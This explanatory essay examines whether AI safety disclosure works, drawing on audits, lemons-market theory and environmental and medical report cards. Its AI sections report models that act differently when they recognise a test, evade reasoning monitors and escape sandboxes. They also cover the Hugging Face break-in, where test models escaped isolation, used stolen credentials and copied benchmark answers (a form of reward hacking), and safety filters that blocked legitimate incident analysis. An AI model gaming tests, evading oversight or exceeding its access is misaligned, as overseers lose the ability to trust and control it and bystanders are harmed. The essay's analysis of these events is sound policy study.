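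An outside assessment can be useful even if the evidence behind it stays private. Calder's auditor does not publish its working papers either, and investors rely on its short opinion that the accounts are fair. But the auditor follows published standards that all auditors follow, it must have access to the company's books before it signs, and investors can sue it for carelessness. METR had to devise its own method, worked with what Anthropic agreed to show it, and is not legally liable to readers if it is wrong, so they have to trust its competence and independence.

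METR gave readers some facts for judging its independence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. An auditor paid by the company it audits faces a similar temptation to be agreeable, but the company must at least hire some auditor, whereas no American law yet requires a developer to give access to METR or any similar organization.

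### Why safety evidence is harder to check than accounts

If Calder reports a payment from a customer, its auditor can ask the customer and look at the bank statement. Accountants disagree about some things, such as when to count a sale, but they work from shared rules and recorded events. AI developers have no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous a model is or how much faster research has become. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 came from applying different reasonable methods to the same benchmarks.

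Measurement is also getting harder as models improve. A test stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, and ai.rud.is reports that this had happened to Anthropic's best tests of whether its models could automate research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR staff have had the same difficulty with publicly available models. A developer that runs out of good tests has to rely on weaker evidence, such as polls of its employees. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher can prepare ten experiments in an afternoon and still have to wait for the computers to run them.

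The developer usually chooses the tests as well. Tarn, the imaginary developer whose filter blocked 99 percent of harmful requests, decided who would write the requests and what would count as blocking one. An outside firm could repeat the test exactly and get 99 percent again. That would confirm Tarn's figure, but it would not show whether the filter blocks requests worded in ways that Tarn's biologists never thought of.

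Testing a model also raises a problem that accountants do not have, because the model may recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose Tarn runs 10,000 tests to see whether its model will disable the software that monitors it, and the model does so in ten of them. Tarn reports a rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognised 9,000 of the tests and behaved well in all of those, the ten failures all came from the 1,000 runs it took to be real, and the rate to expect in ordinary use is 1 in 100. Tarn would have reported its results accurately but understated the danger tenfold.

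The figures are invented, but developers do see signs that models know when they are being tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its system card reports that the model showed more of these signs than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Those monitors matter because many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an examiner a second source of evidence. If Tarn's model wrote "this looks like a test" before behaving well, Tarn could set the result aside. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that this source is becoming less reliable. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked. When the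 institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If that pattern holds, even a developer trying to be honest will find it harder to give convincing evidence about each new generation of models.

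### What could make the reports more reliable

Employees know things that a published report leaves out, and SB 53 protects some who speak up. This protection might not have helped with the August report. The public wording was close to Anthropic's central estimate, so an employee would have struggled to call it false. SB 53 also does not list the automation of AI research among its catastrophic risks, so an employee who revealed the private version might not have qualified for protection. Whistleblower protection is better suited to clearer misconduct, such as a developer reporting a test it never ran.

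Outside reviewers can catch subtler faults, as METR did with the survey answer and the factor of two, but much depends on the terms of their review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and made no redactions. But if a developer vetoes a harsh review, the public may never learn that it was written.

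The terms for the November work were better, because METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that developers use in-house. All of this work depended on the companies' consent. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act would not need their consent, but the auditor would check only whether a developer had followed its framework, and might never ask whether a sentence about the speed of research was misleading.

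Publicly comparing companies' transparency has had mixed results. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 to 58 between its first two editions, after the researchers showed each company where it stood and invited it to disclose more. It then fell to 40. Some companies will evidently publish more to improve a score, but nothing obliges them to continue. Stanford HAI concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it.

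Supporters of disclosure can fairly reply that critics found most of these faults by reading what developers had published. Anthropic announced the end of its pause commitment and reported the gap in its own filter. OpenAI published the evidence that its new model was better at recognising tests. Without these documents, outsiders would know less and companies would have fewer statements to live up to. The factor of two fits that argument less well. Anthropic's public report gave METR a claim to test, but METR could test it only because it had also read the private version. For almost three months, everyone else had to take "not yet" on trust.

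## Do users, bystanders and regulators have an investor's information problem?

Even if every AI safety report were accurate and complete, the people a dangerous model might hurt would often have no say in whether anyone bought or used it. The economic theory behind disclosure is mainly about sellers and buyers, and gives little reason to expect that information alone will protect anyone else.

### Why sellers reveal what they know

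Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how a market can fail when only the sellers know the quality of their goods. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) Suppose three people are selling used cars that look alike. The cars are worth $10,000, $6,000 and $2,000 to a buyer, and each is worth $1,000 less than that to its owner, so all three sales would leave both sides better off. Buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they offer the average, $6,000. The owner of the best car would rather keep it than sell at that price. Buyers expect this and cut their offer to $4,000, the average of the other two, so the owner of the middle car won't sell either. Only the worst car sells, for $2,000.

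In Akerlof's example, no car sells. Owners value their cars at anywhere from 0 to 2, with every value equally common, and a buyer values each car at 1.5 times as much as its owner does. At a price p of 2 or less, owners offer only the cars they value below p, which are worth p/2 to them on average. Those cars are worth an average of 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, who therefore refuses to pay p. No car sells at a price above 2 either, because even with every car on offer, the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

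Now suppose that each of the three owners can get a free mechanic's certificate that nobody can forge. The owner of the best car shows the certificate and gets $10,000. Buyers will then pay at most $4,000 for a car without one, so the owner of the middling car also shows a certificate and gets $6,000. The owner who shows no certificate must be selling the worst car. All three cars sell at the right price, even though no law requires certificates.

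Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, found that this happens even when there is only one seller. In his example, buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller labels it "at least six", it must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise concluded that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

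The argument needs several assumptions:

- Sellers do not lie.
- Anyone can check what they disclose, at no cost.
- Explaining it to buyers also costs nothing.
- Buyers know that the seller knows the truth, and they draw the right conclusion from silence.
- Buyers will pay more for better quality.

AI safety reports fit these assumptions badly. Grossman himself gave the example of a doctor who has researched ulcers. To explain the research properly, the doctor might have to give the patient four years of medical training. The doctor could instead claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor, which is quick to say but impossible to verify. A developer has much the same choice between a long technical argument and a statement that its model is safe. The developer may also not know whether the model is safe. If it publishes nothing about whether the model can help make a pathogen, it may be hiding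 a bad result or it may never have run the test.

Grossman suggested that sellers whose buyers can't check quality could offer a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate customers whose data its model leaks. But the developer has no contract with a hospital that one of its customers attacks using the model.

The last assumption fails even if the report is perfectly clear. Suppose three developers sell equally useful models at the same price, but the models' expected harms to strangers are 10, 80 and 200 units. Buyers who care only about their own interests would pay the same for all three, even if they knew these figures. The safest developer therefore gains no sales by publishing its figure, and the most dangerous can withhold its own without losing any. This may help explain why xAI and Midjourney could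 publish nothing about their models' risks in 2025. It also fits the Stanford-led researchers' finding that companies selling to other businesses were more open, since business customers will pay for information about risks to themselves.

### Why a mandate may still help

If buyers always treated a seller's silence as a bad sign, a law against lying would be enough. Two articles published in 1984 disagreed about how far investors do this. *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors*, by the law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, argued that a company that wants investors' money has good reason to tell them what they want to know, and to hire an auditor so that they believe it. Easterbrook and Fischel thought the better argument for requiring disclosure was that it helps people who do not pay for it. If Calder, the imaginary company with the five-dollar shares, publishes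 its costs, it helps its competitors and their investors as well as its own. Calder gets nothing in return for helping the others, so it will publish less than the whole group would want. Easterbrook and Fischel were still not convinced that the benefits of the federal rules exceeded the costs.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, made a stronger case for compulsory disclosure in *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System*. Coffee trusted managers less, because their interests can differ from those of shareholders. Managers who hope to buy the company, for instance, have a reason to hide good news until they have bought it. He also argued that analysts do too little useful research, because other people soon profit from what they find. And he thought they waste effort repeating one another's work. If ten analysts each spend $20,000 finding out whether Calder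 has lost a customer, they spend $200,000 on a fact that Calder could have published almost for free.

Both arguments apply to AI. Outside researchers may spend months discovering a weakness the developer already knows about, and one developer's account of a failed safeguard can help its competitors repair theirs. These are good reasons to require publication even if some companies already publish. But Easterbrook and Fischel's argument concerns outsiders who benefit from information. A mandate can give them more of it without helping outsiders whom the product may injure.

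### A sale that both sides want

Suppose a model is worth 100 to its buyer and costs 60 to supply. Its expected harm is 5 to the buyer and 80 to other people. The 80 might come from a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does 80,000 in harm. If the developer sells at cost, a fully informed buyer gains 100 − 60 − 5 = 35, but society loses 45 after subtracting the 80 in harm to other people.

A buyer who knew nothing of the risks would expect to gain 40. A perfect safety report would lower that expected gain to 35, so the sale would still go ahead. The developer and the buyer would both gain at any price between 60 and 95.

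Now suppose the developer could spend another 10 on a safeguard that cuts the harm to others from 80 to 5. Society would gain a net 65, but the safeguard does nothing for the buyer. A competitor that leaves it out can charge 10 less, and disclosure helps buyers see that the competitor's model is cheaper and just as good for them.

| What happens | Gain that developer and buyer share | Result for society |
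|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure only | 35 | −45 |
| Full disclosure, and the developer adds the safeguard | 25 | +20 |
| The developer must pay for all harm to others and has no safeguard | −45, so they make no sale | 0 |
| The developer must pay for all harm to others and adds the safeguard | 20 | +20 |

The figures are invented. Real models may be much less dangerous, and they may also benefit people who never use them, for example by speeding up medical research. If the model in the example brought these people benefits worth 50, society would gain 5 from the sale even without the safeguard. The example shows only that a buyer's informed decision is a poor guide to whether a release is good for society.

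Shares are different because the person who decides to buy also bears most of the loss. An informed investor will not pay $5 for a Calder share worth $2. In a broad market, the price also reflects experts' judgment, so even investors who don't read the disclosures benefit from it.

The price of an AI model does not protect people in this way. Suppose experts read the safety report of Tarn, the imaginary developer with the 99 percent filter, and conclude that the model could help someone shut down a hospital. Tarn would have no particular reason to lower its subscription price, because the model would be as useful to most customers as before. Even if the price did fall, that would not make the hospital any safer.

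### What each reader can do

The people who might read an AI safety report want different things from it.

| Reader | What they need to know | Can they understand the report? | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor in shares, for comparison | Whether the share is worth its price | Often, through analysts and the market price | Refuse to buy, sell, or sue |
| Consumer | Whether the model will mislead or harm them | Rarely | Switch to another model |
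| Business customer | Whether the model is reliable and secure in their own systems | Often, if they employ specialists | Test it, negotiate, or switch |
| Insurer | How likely claims are, and how large | Partly, but has few past claims to work from | Charge more, demand safeguards, or refuse cover |
| Regulator | Whether the risk to the public is acceptable | Yes, with enough experts and access | Whatever the law allows |
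| Bystander | Whether someone else's model will hurt them | Rarely | Take precautions, or sue afterwards |

The report may not answer consumers' questions, since SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks. Some consumers would also give up a dangerous model to protect strangers, but this may achieve little. Suppose ten million people use Tarn's model and three of them want to make a weapon. If a million of the others cancel their subscriptions, those three still have the model. The lost revenue might lead Tarn to improve its filter, but only if enough people leave because the model is dangerous and Tarn knows why they left.

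Business customers can make better use of disclosures. They can question the developer before signing a contract, test the model themselves and insist on compensation if it fails. This also protects some other people. A hospital group that wants an AI model for diagnosis will ask how often it makes mistakes, partly because injured patients could sue the hospital. It has much less reason to pay for a filter that stops a different customer from making a pathogen. A very large buyer, especially a government, could protect the public by refusing to deal with any developer that lacks such a filter, but only if it put the public interest ahead of getting the cheapest or most capable model.

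Insurers could do more, provided the law makes developers pay for harm to strangers. In the example with a harm of 80, an insurer that covered all of it would have to charge Tarn at least 80, which would make the model too expensive to sell. If Tarn added the safeguard, the premium could fall to about 5. The insurer would be protecting strangers because it would otherwise have to compensate them.

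Nuclear power offers some precedent for this. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators by how well they manage risk, not only by whether they meet the legal minimum. Operators that can document good management may find it easier to get insurance and finance.

But an insurer also has Akerlof's problem, with the roles reversed, because the customer knows more about the risk than the insurer does. Akerlof used this to explain why Americans over 65 had such difficulty buying medical insurance in the 1960s. When insurers raised the premium, the healthiest people dropped out, so the average customer became more expensive to insure. An AI insurer that charged every developer the same premium could lose the ones that knew they were safe. To avoid this, it would need to inspect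 each developer's tests and security, including details that the developer would never publish.

Insurance also has limits in a catastrophe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident at the amount of insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not limit the harm an accident could do. Suppose Tarn's disaster would cost 80,000, but Tarn and its insurer could never have to pay more than 10,000. A 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 10,000 costs them 10 on average. Tarn and its buyer still share a gain of 25, so the sale goes ahead and society still loses 45. The safeguard would cost 10, and if it made the disaster sixteen times less likely, it would save Tarn and the insurer only a little over 9 in expected payments, so Tarn would not want it.

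### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models harmed a bystander before anyone could read a report on the most important of them. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it.

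Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from its own models. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the classifiers that block dangerous activity in its public products. OpenAI identified two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never intended to release.

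OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment that let the models install software packages but gave them no direct access to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied the packages and used it to escape the environment. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers. They used stolen credentials and further flaws to break into its servers and copied solutions from its production database.

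The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The models took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. They do not seem to have been trying to cause damage. A Hugging Face employee noted that whenever the models issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulated the result. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 production servers, took complete control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts on four outside services.

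Hugging Face knows far more about AI than most potential victims and could have understood a technical report on the prototype, but no report existed, and Hugging Face had no opportunity to refuse the test. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish a report on a model it used only in-house, and OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in to California, since nobody was killed or injured.

The timing is also a problem for relying solely on approval before release. Kierans and colleagues had warned a year earlier that AI risks arise during development as well as after a model comes into use. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype, so an official who could only block releases would have had nothing to block. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

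Information can still help bystanders defend themselves. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked much of the work because it contained real attack commands. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and advised others to have one ready before they needed it. Suppose such advice led the strangers in the numerical example to spend 20 on precautions that cut their expected harm from 80 to 30. Their total loss would fall from 80 to 50, but society would still lose 15 from the sale, and the strangers would be paying to protect themselves from a product they had not chosen.

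### Can publication protect people who never read it?

Bad investments can hurt bystanders too, as they did in 2008, which makes the contrast between shares and AI less sharp. But governments do not rely on disclosure alone to prevent banking crises. They make banks hold a minimum of capital and send examiners to inspect records the public never sees. American bank supervisors can also order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. For harm that spreads to outsiders, banking law is a closer financial precedent for frontier AI than the 1933 Act.

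Published information may also protect bystanders through the courts. In a negligence case, an American court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it can decide that the industry's usual practice falls short. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat owner liable for cargo lost because the tugs had no working radio receivers. Most other tugs had none either, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Published safety frameworks could give an injured hospital similar evidence. If several developers wrote that they cut their test systems off from the internet completely, another developer would find it harder to argue that this was impractical.

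The threat of a lawsuit can change a developer's decision even if the developer expects to pay for only some of the harm it causes. In the earlier example, the developer and the buyer share a gain of 35, and the sale causes 80 in harm to others. The sale becomes unprofitable once the developer expects to pay more than 35 of that 80, so even unreliable courts might stop the sale or persuade the developer to add the safeguard. This is probably the best argument that disclosure can protect people who never read it. It holds only if the law requires developers to compensate strangers and victims can find out who was responsible. Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. The developer must also have enough money to pay, which it may not after a catastrophe.

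Publication can also help employees, who can compare what their company promises with what they see at work. But employees need someone who will act on their concerns. According to Axios, about a month before a June 27 security alert, an OpenAI team had noticed that agents were getting onto the internet without permission. When the alert came, the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. The attack on Hugging Face began twelve days later.

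Politicians responded quickly once the incident was public. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a new bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In August, the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Kelley reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act.

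This is good evidence that publicity can move lawmakers. The House bill would give the government a power to intervene, which suggests that lawmakers thought this power was missing. But all of this came after the break-in, and much of it depended on Hugging Face's willingness to announce that it had been hacked. Voters and courts can learn from a first accident and prevent the next one, but for risks that could kill many people at once, the first accident may matter most.

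### What a regulator needs

A regulator can act for people who have no part in the sale, but a public report will rarely give it enough information to do so. To judge Tarn's filter, the regulator would want to see the wordings that nearly got through, the attempts Tarn left out of its figures, and Tarn's reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. Tarn could not safely publish all of this.

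*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different information to different readers. Only government would receive details of current and planned training runs, including the data, the computing power and the reward functions, which determine what behaviour the training reinforces. Developers would share test results and information about safeguards, accidents and near misses with government, independent experts and one another. A developer would receive other companies' information only if it contributed its own. The paper compares government's access with aviation, where officials can inspect new aircraft technology thoroughly, and with finance, where regulators have privileged access to new products.

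The Hugging Face case shows why records of training and near misses are useful. OpenAI later found that its training may have encouraged some of the behaviour behind the attack. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward for succeeding. An official who saw that record might have asked how often this happened and whether the same model was about to take a hacking test. A public system card would probably mention the problem only if the developer had already noticed it and thought it important.

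A near-miss rule could also have given an earlier warning. If OpenAI had been required to report the June 27 alert within 72 hours, a regulator would have known by June 30, nine days before the attack began. But OpenAI's staff had decided the alert did not justify stopping the test, and they might also have decided it was not worth reporting. A useful rule would have to specify events that developers must report even if they consider them minor, such as an agent reaching the internet when it should not have been able to.

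The regulator would then need the power to act. Without it, an official who read the report on June 30 could have asked OpenAI to stop the test, but OpenAI could have declined. In the numerical example, an official who knows that a model carries 80 of harm to others can prevent the loss only by requiring the safeguard, blocking the release or making the developer pay.

According to Kolt and colleagues, a government body that receives this information needs experts who can understand it, independence from the companies, security good enough to protect the files, and the legal authority and resources to respond. Security matters especially because a regulator that collected every developer's unpatched flaws would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. Kolt and colleagues say that governments still have to build this combination, and suggest that existing cybersecurity and biosecurity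 agencies might each receive the reports in their own field.

Confidential reporting makes it hard for the public to tell whether the regulator is competent or too friendly with the companies. Kolt and colleagues would reduce this problem by giving independent experts much of the same safety information and having them advise the government. A regulator could also publish its decisions and as much of its reasoning as is safe, which would at least let voters see when it had known about a danger and chosen not to act.

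## What has disclosure achieved where others bear the harm?

American lawmakers have often used disclosure to protect people who never chose the product, such as families who live near a factory. In the better studies, the harm fell, usually by 8 to 33 percent. But these laws all dealt with harms common enough to be counted, so they are only indirect evidence about rare disasters.

### Did pollution really fall?

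In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Congress responded with the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires American factories to publish the amounts of toxic chemicals they release each year. According to The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012), the hope was that neighbours, consumers and activists would put pressure on polluters and the government would spend less on enforcement.

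The first figures came out in 1989. James Hamilton, in *Pollution as News* (1995), found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of the release, and that journalists were more likely to write about the heavier polluters. So the figures were bad news that investors had not expected. But investors may only have been worried about lawsuits and clean-up costs, and a lower share price does not in itself reduce pollution.

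Reported releases fell by 37 percent between 1988 and 1993. According to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, this apparent success convinced legal scholars and regulators that a new era in environmental law had begun, and many more disclosure rules followed.

Some of the reported fall probably did not happen. Factories usually calculated their releases instead of measuring them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that factories reported. They also checked the first digits of the reported figures, because in many kinds of data far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit the expected pattern, which suggests that those estimates were inaccurate.

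The reporting threshold also distorted the figures. A factory that cuts its use of a solvent from 26,000 pounds a year to 24,000 can fall below the 25,000-pound threshold for reporting. Its reported releases then drop to zero, although its real releases have hardly changed. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that this could explain up to 40 percent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. The threshold made comparisons between factories unreliable too. If factories were sorted into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, up to 45 percent of the placements could be wrong.

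Even the real reductions may have had other causes. Bui's study of oil refineries, *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found that their reductions in toxic releases were closely tied to ordinary limits on other pollutants. Hamilton concluded in a 2005 book that nobody could say how much of the reported decline came from publishing the figures.

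### Water and mines

The evidence from drinking water is better because researchers can compare suppliers under stricter and looser disclosure rules. Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to produce a yearly report for customers that lists any violations of federal standards. The largest must mail it to every household, while the smallest need only provide it on request.

*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) covers 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. The larger suppliers had been breaking the rules about once every two years. Once they had to mail their reports to customers, their total violations fell by 30 to 44 percent and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

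In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) repeated the exercise with 46,900 suppliers across the country. They matched suppliers just subject to a stricter disclosure duty with similar ones that weren't, and found a drop in violations of about 33 percent that lasted at least four years. Most of the drop came from requiring suppliers to publish their reports in a local newspaper rather than provide them only on request. The study found little reliable evidence that mailing the reports or posting them online reduced violations further.

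Both studies counted recorded violations, and the records were incomplete. Federal auditors estimated that states reported only 76 percent of health violations to the national database. Suppliers can also avoid finding a violation by choosing when to take samples, as some in Massachusetts had done. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally. They did test whether suppliers were adding more disinfectant to reduce the violations that worry customers most, and found no sign of it. Extra disinfectant kills bacteria but creates by-products that may cause cancer, so it could increase other violations.

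It is not obvious why the reports worked, since customers can't switch suppliers. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead suspected that managers feared a political reaction. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything new, because they already had to monitor their water. But in the national study, the effect did not vary with customers' income, education or politics, and Bennear, Olmstead and Baker thought that suppliers had probably improved how they worked. Either way, suppliers were reporting breaches of limits that the government already enforced, and Bennear and Olmstead describe disclosure here as a complement to regulation, not a replacement for it.

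The reports also did not prevent the lead contamination of drinking water in Flint, Michigan, which began in 2014. Officials there dropped two high samples from the city's results, which brought the reported lead level below the federal action level. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure laws, found that the reports had improved little over the years.

Mine safety is an unusual test of disclosure because the safety records were already public. Twenty-nine miners died in April 2010 when the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia exploded. According to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site, inspectors had cited the mine for more than 600 safety violations in the previous 18 months. Anyone could look up these citations on a government website. Congress then added a section to the Dodd-Frank Act, its 2010 overhaul of financial regulation, requiring mine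 owners registered with the SEC to repeat their safety records in their financial reports. They also had to file a prompt notice whenever inspectors found an imminent danger.

Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared mines whose owners had this duty with mines whose owners didn't. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that citations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while productivity dropped by 0.9 percent. They also found that when a safety problem appeared in a prompt securities filing as well as on the website, the typical share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse than when it appeared on the website alone, and mutual funds cut their holdings by more than twice as much.

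Investors evidently had not been checking the safety website. But the two groups of owners may also have differed in other ways. Massey Energy, which owned Upper Big Branch, was a listed company, so the explosion itself may have frightened other listed owners into improving. *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets*, a case study of one mining company, found no significant share-price response to the company's periodic safety reports. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, objects that a rule for SEC-registered companies (151 in the study) does not protect miners who work for other owners.

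### Factories that watch one another

Greenhouse gases are closer to AI in one respect, because the harm is spread so widely that few victims have much reason to complain about a particular plant. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began collecting emissions figures from more than 6,200 industrial sites, which produced about half of the country's emissions. It first published them in January 2012.

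Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared these sites with similar ones in Canada, which had been publishing their emissions since 2004. Emissions at the American sites fell by 7.9 percent after their figures were published. Managers seem to have made cuts after comparing their emissions with those of competitors. Plants that turned out to emit more than their peers for the same output made larger cuts, as did companies that habitually studied competitors' financial reports. Cuts were also larger in states whose senators supported action on climate change, which suggests that companies were worried about future laws. Tomar found little sign of pressure from investors, customers or the general public.

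When the sites were reporting only to the EPA, their emissions did not fall significantly. This finding is weaker than the main result because Tomar had to estimate emissions from before 2010. Still, it suggests that AI laws may not change companies' behavior much if they send the most useful information to officials in private. The parallel is not exact, because the EPA was not using the figures to limit emissions and had never punished a company for breaking the reporting rules. Companies might take private reports more seriously if the agency reading them could stop a release.

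Companies can also move the harm to where nobody has to report it. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) summarises a study of power plants, which had to report under the program if they emitted more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year. Emission rates fell by 7 percent at the plants that had to report. But some owners also had smaller plants below the threshold, and emission rates at those plants rose by 25 to 56 percent. In a later version of the study, Yang, Muller and Liang found that the reduction disappeared when they added up all of a company's plants.

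An AI developer could do something similar by training a model just below the 10^26 threshold. It could also keep its most dangerous model in-house, where California requires no public report on it.

Neighbours can do more where the damage is local. Fracking companies pump fluid underground to release oil and gas, and can pollute nearby streams with salty wastewater. Several states made them disclose what they were doing at each well. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023), in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, measured the salts in rivers and found that fracking's effect on salt levels fell by 9 to 14 percent. These measurements did not come from the companies, so they avoid the main weakness of the toxics inventory. The improvement was greatest in places with active local media and protest groups, according to a later summary by Bonetti and colleagues (2025), and drilling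 did not decline much.

Disclosure rules also need continuing political support. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reported in August that the federal emissions program was under threat. The oil and gas industry was trying to save it while weakening the rules on methane.

### Grades for restaurants and surgeons

Restaurant hygiene grades were for years the favourite example of successful disclosure. Los Angeles County introduced them in 1998, with letter grades based on inspections and displayed in restaurant windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, that diners favoured restaurants with better grades, and that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

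Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined the hospital figures in 2019 with more years of data. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades came in, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The same test showed the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. There is no longer good evidence that the grades reduced illness, though diners may well have paid attention to them. The higher inspection scores aren't conclusive either, because an inspector may hesitate to give a restaurant 89 when 90 would earn it an A.

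Report cards for heart surgery may have done harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates from bypass operations for individual hospitals and surgeons. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, who each have a 2 percent risk of dying, and ten very sick ones, who each have a 20 percent risk. On average 3.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest, the average death rate drops to 2 percent, although the surgeon is no better and the ten may have lost their best chance of survival. The states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can notice things about a patient that the records leave out.

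In a 2003 study of elderly heart patients across the country, David Dranove and colleagues concluded that this had happened. In the two states with report cards, surgery shifted towards healthier patients. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but overall, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest. The study covered only the first few years, and hospitals may have used the figures better later.

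If a league table ranked AI developers by the share of harmful requests their filters block, a developer could improve its score by testing its filter on easier requests or by making the filter so strict that it also blocks legitimate work. Filters blocked legitimate work when Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse the attack on its own servers.

### Who has to read the reports?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that disclosure rules rarely work, because they require lawmakers to ask for the right information, companies to present it well, and ordinary people to read it, understand it and make better decisions. They said that each document is too long and that people get far too many. They also argued that legislators like disclosure because it looks like action and costs the government little, so it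 can take the place of a law that would do more.

Their first argument is convincing for mortgage papers and privacy policies, and few members of the public will read a 186-page Risk Report from Anthropic. But it doesn't undermine the best results above. Mine owners responded to fund managers, and factory managers responded to figures from other factories. Most of the people who benefited probably never saw a report. Even with the toxics inventory, Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp note in *Information Disclosure Policy* that the raw data took considerable expertise to interpret, and state governments selected and simplified it.

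The second argument is harder to answer for AI. SB 53 followed Governor Newsom's veto of a stronger bill, and it may have made it easier for legislators to go no further. But because the stronger bill had already failed, the alternative to SB 53 may have been no law at all.

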